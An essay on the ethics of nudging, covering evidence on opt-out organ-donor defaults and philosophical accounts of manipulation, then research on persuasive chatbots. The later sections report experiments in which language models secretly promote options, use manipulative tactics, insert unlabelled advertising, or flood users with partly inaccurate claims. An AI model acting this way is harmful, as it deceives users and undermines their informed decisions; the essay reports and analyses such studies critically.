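A registered donor's organs can be used only if a hospital identifies the donor in time and, in most countries, the family agrees. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules raised actual donation by about 16 percent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. They compared countries that also differ in their hospitals, religions and much else, and could adjust for these differences only roughly. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many.

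Newer studies follow countries through a change in the law. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, looked at Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Donation had been rising 2 to 3 percent a year, and the switch to opt-out neither added to the rise nor sped it up. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. They estimated a gain of 1.2 deceased donors per million people, which could be chance, and a loss of 4.6 living donors per million, which probably was not. Their surveys and experiments suggest that living donation falls because people who think the new law has solved the shortage are less willing to give a kidney to a friend or a stranger.

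On the other side, Felder and Abbasi (2025) found in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* that opt-out countries had between nine and ten more transplants from deceased donors per million people, after allowing for health spending and religion. However, only one of their 26 countries, the Netherlands, changed its law during the study period, so they were again mostly comparing different countries. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from that of whatever led those countries to pass it.

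England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that the share of English families who agreed to donation when a nurse approached them fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025. The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The Netherlands has had more donors since the switch, but the share of all potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent stayed at around 35 percent. The pandemic and falling trust in the health service may explain some of the English decline, so these figures don't show that the law backfired.

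The default greatly changes registers but has little effect on transplants, mainly because families often refuse donation. In both countries, fewer than half of families agree when the dead person had merely not objected. Under English law, relatives should support the person's decision, but in practice they can override it. McLaughlin and Mays (2024) say in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* that Parliament wanted to respect both the dead person's decision and the family's right to overrule it, and that the resulting system achieves neither aim. Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022 under a law much like England's, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, so most of its lead must come from something other than the law.

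This affects whether the default is justified. If steering people is pro tanto wrong, the lives the default saves might outweigh that wrong, but not if it saves hardly any. Whether the default manipulates people is a separate question.

### The claim that some default is unavoidable

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge in 2008, defend nudges with two arguments. The first is that nudges take away no options. Nobody has to donate under an opt-out rule, just as nobody has to take the fruit a cafeteria manager puts at eye level. The second is that choices are always arranged in some way. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a state has to do something with the organs of people who left no instructions. If some influence is inevitable, Thaler and Sunstein see no objection to choosing a good one.

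The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him out onto the platform just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, the fact that accidental influences always affect people's choices doesn't by itself entitle anyone to influence those choices on purpose.

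The story refutes the simple version of the argument, but it doesn't quite match the donor default. The man could have ridden to his stop without aiming at anybody. A parliament that has read about the 2003 experiment knows that either rule will sway people, and keeping the opt-in rule is also a decision. Its reasons for choosing a rule can still be better or worse. Choosing opt-out because most people want to donate and never get round to saying so tries to give them what they want. Choosing it because people who would rather not donate probably won't get round to saying so either is closer to the shove on the subway.

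A state can also avoid much of the problem by making everyone answer. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Thaler and Sunstein themselves preferred this for organ donation, and guessed that it might produce as many registrations as presumed consent. Results have been disappointing. In 2014 Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth reported that registrations fell in California after it began requiring a yes or no. When Virginia asked its residents, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. The Netherlands also asks every adult, but it still needs a rule for those who don't reply, and records them as having "no objection". Requiring a choice therefore reduces the number of people the default affects, but doesn't remove the default.

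### Applying four tests to the donor default

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a nudge can reduce someone's autonomy without limiting her freedom. They described autonomy as people's "control over their own evaluations and deliberation". *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their comparison of two employers. One gives her workers a new option by offering a retirement plan they can join. The other designs a plan around her workers' known weaknesses so that they will save more, which pushes them towards an option without giving them a reason to take it. Hausman and Welch thought that such influence could be worse than open force. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least decided to do so, unlike someone who brushes his teeth because of a hidden message on television.

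By this test, an opt-out rule looks disrespectful to the extent that it relies on inertia. But Hausman and Welch allow shaping where it is unavoidable, and they note that some shaping leaves people's decisions no more distorted than before. Inertia also affects opt-in rules, about as strongly, by keeping people off the register. Hausman and Welch approve of measures that counteract a weakness without favouring an option, such as a cooling-off period or a required choice. Their view therefore supports asking everyone first and using a default only for those who don't answer. Even then, they would say that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", and the usual excuse that it is for the person's own good doesn't apply to donation, because her organs go to somebody else.

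Luc Bovens proposed in 2009 that a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge when she meets it. A government's announcement that it uses nudges in general isn't enough, because a ministry could announce a programme of subliminal messages and viewers would still be unable to notice any particular message. The donor default passes this test easily, since it is in a published law and anyone can look up her status. Schmidt describes a related worry in *Power to Nudge*, that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control democratically. Donor defaults are public enough to meet this worry too, since parliaments debated the laws at length and Swiss voters approved theirs in a referendum.

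But most people are not watchful about what will happen to their organs. Nation.Cymru's *Wales’ landmark opt-out organ donation law has had little impact* (2025) reports a Bangor University finding that, ten years after Wales introduced its rule, many people there still didn't know the law presumed their consent. Bovens's test requires only that a watchful person could detect the influence, so the rule passes even though much of the public hasn't noticed it.

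Under Yashar Saghai's 2013 test, a nudge preserves freedom of choice only if the person could easily resist it. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it, and nothing in her circumstances should make either hard. Ireland's experience suggests that people who know about an opt-out rule can resist it. Its law took effect in June 2025, and almost 40,000 people joined the opt-out register in the first ten days, according to The Irish Times' *Almost 300 people per day on average are opting out* (2026). But an easy form doesn't help someone who has never heard of the law. England has also made opting in more convenient than opting out. Jansen and colleagues report that 89 percent of people who opt in do so while applying for or renewing a driving licence, whereas those who want to opt out have to go to a website or an app, which is easy for most people but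 difficult for those who don't use the internet.

T. M. Wilkinson, also writing in 2013, argued that manipulating someone means intentionally influencing her by methods that pervert her choice, but that it need not infringe her autonomy if she has consented to it. A man who asks his wife to hide his cigarettes can hardly complain that she has interfered with his decisions. The intention condition distinguishes the two parliaments described above, although the hundreds of members of a real parliament may have voted the same way for different reasons. The consent condition is harder to satisfy, because although a majority of those voting in the Swiss referendum accepted the default, the person most likely to object to it is someone who voted no.

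These tests give different results mainly for a person who doesn't know the rule. Bovens's test requires only that she could have found out. Saghai's implies that the default controls her more than a nudge should, and the result of Wilkinson's depends on whether the people who chose the default were counting on her ignorance.

### Whether a default is a reason

All of this assumes that a default is not a reason. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine sets out the usual argument for that assumption. People can decide quickly and automatically or slowly and reflectively. Genuine reasons can only influence reflective decisions, and nudges work on automatic ones, so nudges bypass reasoning.

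Neil Levy rejected this in a 2019 paper, where he argued that nudging is giving reasons. His argument resembles the one about information leakage in the surgeon's choice of words. People who set a default usually pick the option they think suits most people, so someone who is unsure and goes along with it is sensibly taking their advice. She may do this quickly and without noticing, but Levy thinks a mechanism that responds to good evidence is part of her reasoning whether or not she is conscious of it.

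Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein had already found some support for this in 2006. When they asked people to choose a default for organ donation, those who thought people ought to be donors were more likely to choose opt-out. Other participants, who knew only which default a policymaker had chosen, took an opt-out default as a sign that the policymaker thought people ought to be donors.

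Levy's argument works well for the participants in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, who read what the default was and then had to respond to it, but badly for people in Wales who don't know about the opt-out rule, because they can't take advice they haven't received. They are counted as willing donors only through inertia. A default can also be a bad recommendation. If officials set it to suit themselves, people who sensibly trust it will be misled, like the patients of the surgeon who made poor results sound good. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but sees a different danger, that a designer can rely on people to guide themselves to wherever the designer wants them to go.

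### Telling people about the default

Defaults can influence people who know about them, not only those who fail to notice them. George Loewenstein and colleagues found this in 2015 using hypothetical advance directives, documents that say what treatment someone wants if she becomes too ill to speak for herself. Some forms had the option to prolong life already selected, and others had the option to keep the patient comfortable. The researchers told some participants about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default influenced both groups.

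Later experiments have mostly also found that nudges still work when people are told about them. In 2016 Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found that people thought a default was fairer when they were told what it was for, but that it influenced them about as much as before. In 2018 Hendrik Bruns and colleagues gave students money that they could donate to climate protection, with a large donation as the default. Warning them that the default might influence them did not noticeably reduce what they gave. Floor Kroese and colleagues had tested a different nudge outside the laboratory, moving healthy snacks next to the till in railway-station shops. The snacks sold just as well when a sign explained why they were there.

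This is a serious problem for the view that nudges depend on concealment. If manipulation is hidden influence, a default with a clear notice attached is not manipulative, and these experiments suggest that governments could attach the notice without losing much of the default's effect. But disclosing a default doesn't guarantee that it respects people's reasoning, since the nagging teenager hides nothing either. People may stay with a disclosed default because they take it as advice, as Levy would expect, or because they know it is influencing them but have no idea how to correct for it. Steffel and her colleagues found that defaults had less effect when people first spelled out what they wanted. This fits both explanations, because someone who has just worked out her own preferences also has less use for advice.

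### The size of nudge effects, and boosts

Psychologists disagree about how much nudges in general affect behaviour. In early 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published an analysis of more than 200 studies that found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, about two thirds of the people who received a nudge would do better than the average person who didn't. A few months later, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, adjusting for journals' tendency to favour studies that find an effect. The average fell to 0.04, close to zero. They added that results varied widely between studies, so some nudges may well work.

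Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units" had run, 126 of them, on 23 million people. These raised the behaviour in question by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Even an effect this modest can make a cheap letter worth sending. Most of the trials tested changes to letters and emails, so they provide little evidence about defaults. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found a larger average effect for defaults in 2019, 0.68 standard deviations across 58 studies, but selective publication may have inflated this figure too. The donor laws suggest a further reason for caution, which is that a default can have a huge effect on what it directly controls and almost none on the outcome people care about.

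Ralph Hertwig, one of Dallacker's co-authors, and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff have argued for a different kind of intervention, called a boost, which teaches people a skill instead of steering them. A standard example is teaching people to turn percentages into numbers of people. Suppose that out of 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer and nine of those test positive, while 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only nine of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is easy to see from these numbers, but many doctors get it wrong when they read the same facts as percentages. A woman who has learned the method can use it on the next test without help. But if a cafeteria manager moves the fruit back to the bottom shelf, his customers have learned nothing that would lead them to look for it.

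Boosts fit most accounts of respect for autonomy better than nudges do, because a boost requires the person's cooperation and teaches a skill she can use to reach conclusions the teacher dislikes. But boosts take time, and the people who most need them may not attend. A lesson on organ donation could explain how doctors establish death, what the register does and how to raise the subject with relatives. Some people would still forget to register, and the state would still have to decide what to do with their organs when they died.

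### Whether silence is consent

Silence can be a way of agreeing. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed to Tuesday. Simmons thought silence counts as consent only if people know that their consent is at issue, have a reasonable time to object, and know when that time runs out. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not harm them too much.

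The Dutch system comes fairly close to this. The government wrote to adults who had not registered, told them what would happen if they didn't reply, and wrote again to those who still hadn't. Someone who read the letters and ignored them has arguably consented, though without much thought. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Meer mensen als ‘geen bezwaar tegen orgaandonatie’ in Donorregister, vooral jongeren*, 3.4 million Dutch adults, a quarter of the total, were on the register in January 2026 because they had not replied, and people under 25 were especially likely to be. Anyone in Wales who doesn't know about the rule fails Simmons's first condition, and his silence can't be permission because he hasn't decided anything.

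If "presumed consent" means only that most people would have agreed to donate if asked, it is a prediction rather than permission. A surgeon who is confident that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask him. Ben Saunders, who supports opt-out rules, argued in 2012 that consent is something a person does rather than an attitude that others can presume she has. Supporters of these rules then need some other justification for taking organs from people who never consented.

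Michael Gill argued in 2004 that a state that doesn't know what a dead person wanted can make two mistakes. It can remove organs from someone who didn't want to donate, or bury the organs of someone who did. Gill thinks these mistakes are equally bad, because both go against the person's wishes about her own body, so the state should choose the rule that produces fewer of them. The 2003 experiment seems to favour opt-out by a wide margin. If the 79 percent who agreed without a default show what people really want, then for every 100 people, an opt-in rule that records 42 as donors misses 37 who are willing, while an opt-out rule that records 82 wrongly includes about three.

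The margin looks much smaller in real registers. In the Netherlands, according to Jansen and colleagues, 34 percent of people have said yes and 31 percent have said no, with 24 percent silent and the rest leaving the decision to someone else. If the silent people would split in the same proportion as those who answered yes or no, about 13 of every 24 would be willing to donate and 11 would not. Counting them all as donors would then produce nearly as many mistakes as counting none of them. The silent group may be more willing than this, because those who strongly object have the most reason to reply. But Gill's argument depends on that being true, and also on the two mistakes being equally bad. Many people think it is worse to cut into someone's body against her wishes than to fail to carry out a wish to donate.

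In practice the relatives usually decide. Ireland's health service says that it always consults the next of kin and goes ahead only if they agree. Switzerland expects to introduce its opt-out rule in 2027, and Swisstransplant's *Langersehnte Widerspruchsregelung für die Organspende in Sicht* explains that relatives there will be able to object if they know or suspect that the dead person would not have wanted to donate. Irish relatives can also refuse for reasons of their own. In both countries, an explicit decision gives relatives more guidance than silence does. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures showing that hospitals recovered organs from registered people more often than from unregistered ones, by 32 to 44 percentage points. Some of that gap must come from differences between the two groups' families, but some probably comes from the donors' decision to register.

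## Chatbots that persuade with facts

A chatbot can only change someone's mind by giving her things to read, whereas an organ-donor default can steer people who have never heard of it. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. They seem to persuade best by supplying facts, which sounds a lot like informing people or reasoning with them. This makes it harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with their persuasion than if they relied mainly on flattery or fear.

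### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and used 19 models, from small ones that could run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced in May 2025. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

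They tested four things that might make a chatbot more persuasive:

- **Size.** A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also tried a method of their own, in which a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models but less for commercial ones.
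- **Personal information.** Telling the chatbot about the person, or training it on such information, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.
- **Instructions.** Chatbots with instructions to give facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Chatbots did worse than this when told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a method in which canvassers draw people out about their own experiences.

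The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

Chatbots that made more claims also made more mistakes. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by about 16 points and make 22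 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the chatbots did not persuade people by misleading them. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 facts in support of a position runs out of good ones.

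### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then tested chatbots against skilled human persuaders in written conversations. They used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to rely on facts. The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

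| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the chatbot that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved too little to rule out chance.

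Slowing the chatbot down worked much better. Normally it wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The constraint also changed the length of the messages and the time people had to think, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, for both chatbots and people.

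The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

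In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and a chatbot increased them by 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect, though people who talk to chatbots every day may have many such conversations. The participants were also paid, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy.

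### Is a flood of facts manipulative?

Suppose Maya thinks a plan to lower the speed limit on her town's residential streets is a waste of money. A campaign group has set up a chatbot and told it to persuade people with plenty of facts. In ten minutes it gives her 25 claims about braking distances, journey times, the cost of signs and other topics. One is that collisions in a neighbouring town fell by a fifth after a similar change. Maya ends up supporting the plan. In one version of the story, all 25 claims are true. In another, seven are false, including the one about the neighbouring town, where collisions hardly changed.

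On the strictest bypassing account, neither version is manipulative, since Maya read the claims and thought about them. The same is true on the pressure account, because she could have closed the window at any time. On the hidden-influence view, the answer depends on what she knew. If the chatbot began by saying that a campaign group had asked it to argue for the plan, its purpose was not hidden. But she may not have realised how much the number of claims was affecting her, just as shoppers heard the French accordion music without noticing its effect on their choice of wine.

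The trickery account separates the two versions more clearly, because only the second gives Maya a false belief about the neighbouring town. On Hanna's standard, that belief is faulty regardless of what anyone intended. Noggle's standard is harder to apply, because it depends on what the influencer thinks is true. If the campaign group trusted the figure, nobody set out to mislead her. It is also unclear whether the chatbot thinks anything is true.

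The first version may also involve trickery, since a chatbot can leave out everything that counts against the plan. Maya can allow for this if she knows the chatbot is working for a campaign. If she thinks it is a neutral assistant, she is like someone getting advice about cereal from a friend whom the cereal company is secretly paying.

It also matters why large numbers of claims persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point Maya cares about. Both look like rational persuasion. But she might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That is sensible when a person is arguing, because most people would struggle to find 25 facts in favour of a bad idea, but a chatbot can find 25 facts for either side in seconds. In the *Science* paper's experiments,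 chatbots argued whichever side the researchers gave them. If Maya relies on the length of the list, the campaign group benefits from her not having adjusted a rule that was reasonable before such machines existed.

Rational persuasion also requires reasons that the listener can assess and reject. Maya can reject any of the 25 claims, but she gets one every 24 seconds and has no practical way to check them. She is like a patient whose doctor bombards her with technical details.

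On Gorin's account, the method is a problem because it doesn't reliably track reasons. False claims appear to persuade about as well as true ones, so the chatbot might have convinced Maya just as easily if the plan had been a bad one. This could make even the first version manipulative. But a good history lecture would also persuade students if some of the dates were wrong, since few of them would notice. The lecture still tracks the truth because the lecturer checks her facts. When an audience can't tell true claims from false ones, its beliefs depend on how careful the speaker is. A chatbot that gets 38 percent of its claims wrong is not careful, and neither is a campaign group that uses it without checking. If the group had checked every claim and included the best arguments on the other side, the case for calling the persuasion manipulative would be weak.

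The debaters' listeners couldn't check much either, and a chatbot working at human speed was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. So if unchecked claims make Maya's conversation manipulative, much ordinary political argument is at least slightly manipulative too.

### Experiments with manipulative chatbots

Other researchers have given chatbots hidden goals. In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third only read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which was secretly promoting an option. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they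 gave it the same kind of goal without mentioning such tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

The team separates two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from trying to get around someone's reasoning, and all manipulation involves it under the team's definition. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The team measured process harm by counting how many of the model's replies about public policy contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency. They measured outcome harm by looking at whether people changed their minds, signed petitions or risked small amounts of money.

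Replies contained at least one manipulative tactic 30.3 percent of the time when the instructions asked for such tactics and 8.8 percent when they did not. Yet in most comparisons, the model with manipulative instructions changed people's beliefs and behaviour no more than the model without them. People were less likely to go along with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged outsiders. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where it did worse than the cards in one comparison.

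This is good evidence that counting tactics doesn't show how much a chatbot will influence people. It is weaker evidence of how often the model manipulated them. A fair argument can also change someone's mind, which is why the team calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". The list of eight tactics is also incomplete. A chatbot that truthfully recited ten facts in favour of a fund and left out the reasons to avoid it would be counted as using none of them, even though it was hiding its goal. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, even participants who met no tactics may have been manipulated.

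*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that a chatbot with a hidden goal could steer people toward harmful options without being given a list of tactics. Its 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products designed to make the buyer dependent on them. One chatbot tried to help, one secretly promoted a harmful option, and one did the same with a list of psychological tactics.

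In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the second chatbot and 60 percent with the third, compared with 28 percent with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62 percent for the second chatbot and 36 percent for the helpful one.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 percent. Most people rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful. In the purchasing decisions, 29 percent of people who used the chatbot with the extra tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those who used the simpler manipulative one. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective, though the study was small and nobody was spending real money.

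The most realistic hidden goal is probably to sell something. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that guessed users' interests and personality from what they typed and worked a suitable product into its answers. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. The 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertising, unlabelled advertising or labelled advertising, and did not know that the experiment was about advertising. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertising more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. Of those shown labelled advertising, 49 percent noticed no advertisements. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, participants described it as manipulative and deceptive.

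Two of the researchers, Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, later wrote in an article republished by Inside Retail that some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. The study shows more about what people thought of the answers than about what they went on to buy. Still, half the people shown the labelled version missed the label, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that disclosure will solve this.

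In the experiments by Sabour's and Akbulut's teams, chatbots with a hidden goal had little more influence when they were also given manipulative tactics. In the *Science* paper, chatbots that already made many claims were no more persuasive when told to lie. A definition based on a list of tactics would miss much of this influence. Gorin's and Klenk's definitions, which are based on what the influencer is aiming at and how carefully, fit it better. But in all these experiments, researchers had written the aims into the chatbot's instructions.

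### Manipulation without intention

It is harder to say who is manipulating whom when nobody has written such instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o was both more persuasive and less accurate than the older one. OpenAI has not published enough about the model's training for outsiders to know why. Suppose the company was only trying to make the model more helpful and made it more persuasive by accident. If manipulation has to be intentional, as Noggle thinks, it isn't obvious that anyone manipulated the people who talked to the model.

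*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes the same difficulty with social media and considers whether an intention might be found in the company as a whole, its staff or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to reveal much. Each employee may truthfully say that she never foresaw the effect. Whether algorithms have intentions is even more controversial.

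One response is to define "intention" in a way that fits machines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) counts a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This leaves open whether the system has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a mathematical definition, but it assumes that the system makes close to the best possible use of a model of causes and effects, and notes that it is unclear how far this is true of language models. Both definitions are clear enough, but nobody can yet say with confidence when a chatbot meets them.

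Another response is to drop the requirement. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues that a language system can behave manipulatively without intending to manipulate. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson developed this idea in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative machines*. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise it, Pepp and colleagues suggest that people might speak as if machines could manipulate, even if machines don't literally do so, and ask what purpose the concept should serve. They propose that a machine's behaviour is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in a certain way.

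Graff illustrates this with a woman called Alice, who sees photos of her friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets. The algorithm put them in that order because it had learned that people like her are more likely to click on such an advertisement when they feel left out. If her friend Brandon invites her to the concert at the same moment, his message might affect her in the same way, but that isn't why he sent it. So the algorithm may be manipulating Alice, while Brandon is not.

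In the *Science* paper, the chatbot that picked from at least 12 possible replies also meets this condition. It sent each message because a second model had predicted that the message would change the person's mind. This alone doesn't make the messages manipulative, because the proposal gives only a necessary condition and leaves open what kind of influence counts. If GPT-4o's persuasiveness was an accident, the proposal implies that GPT-4o was not manipulating anyone.

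Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular result. The objection is weaker than it seems, because knowing what the training rewarded may be enough. We can know that a system trained to get clicks shows people things because they tend to click on them, without tracing every calculation.

Klenk's definition also covers the accidental case, since a chatbot that produces whatever users rate most highly isn't choosing its words to reveal reasons to them. Sven Nyholm's chapter in the same book as *Manipulative machines* is about technological manipulation as a threat to meaning in life. That threat might not depend on anyone's intentions either. Someone who has spent years on a project that a machine steered her towards may feel that it was never really hers, even if she learns that the steering was accidental.

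The last approach looks at the people responsible for the machine rather than the machine itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways of attributing an intention to an AI system, including by what its designers wanted, what the product is for, what its user intends and what effects were foreseeable. Its example is Replika, an AI companion app whose advertising promised an "actual emotional connection" with an AI that seems almost human, which makes it hard to claim that users became attached by accident.

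Graff thinks online influence is pro tanto wrong, whatever the company intends, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the company could have refrained from it. He treats the fault as a kind of negligence, like a builder leaving a hole in the pavement without meaning anyone to fall in. He doesn't mind whether people call it manipulation.

This answer seems the most useful for deciding whom to blame, because developers can test their products and change them. It also holds developers to a stricter standard as evidence accumulates. In 2023 a company might reasonably have said that it didn't know a more persuasive chatbot would be less accurate, but it couldn't reasonably say so after the *Science* paper. However, the answer depends on what counts as undermining autonomy, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over how much a large number of true claims undermines Maya's.

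### Rules against manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique aims to seriously distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

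The Act therefore doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it defines the offence mainly by its outcome. Maya's chatbot would almost certainly be legal even in the second version, since supporting a lower speed limit does her no significant harm. A chatbot that secretly promoted a calorie-counting app would probably be legal too. One that talked people into spending their savings on a nonexistent product would be much more likely to break the law. The harm requirement keeps regulators away from trivial cases, but it is poorly suited to influence that does a little harm to each of millions of people.

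The Act's wording on intention is a compromise. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, but the ban can also apply when a system affects behaviour without aiming to, and the Act's introductory text says that the company need not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban go further, saying that it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it better feedback, even if nobody intended this. That is close to the view that blames careless designers. The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about its aims and based on accurate information that people can evaluate. A chatbot that gets more than a third of its claims wrong would have trouble qualifying for this exemption, though the ban would still require significant harm.

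AI developers have written stricter rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea that a feeling should fit the situation. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

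That test would catch the unlabelled advertisements but not the flood of claims, because a chatbot could announce that it was about to give Maya 25 facts. Anthropic's rules on honesty matter more there, since under them Claude should not state things it believes to be false or sound more certain than it is. But under the constitution, arguing one side doesn't count as lying when someone has asked for it. In Maya's case the campaign group asked for it, but Maya has to decide what to believe.

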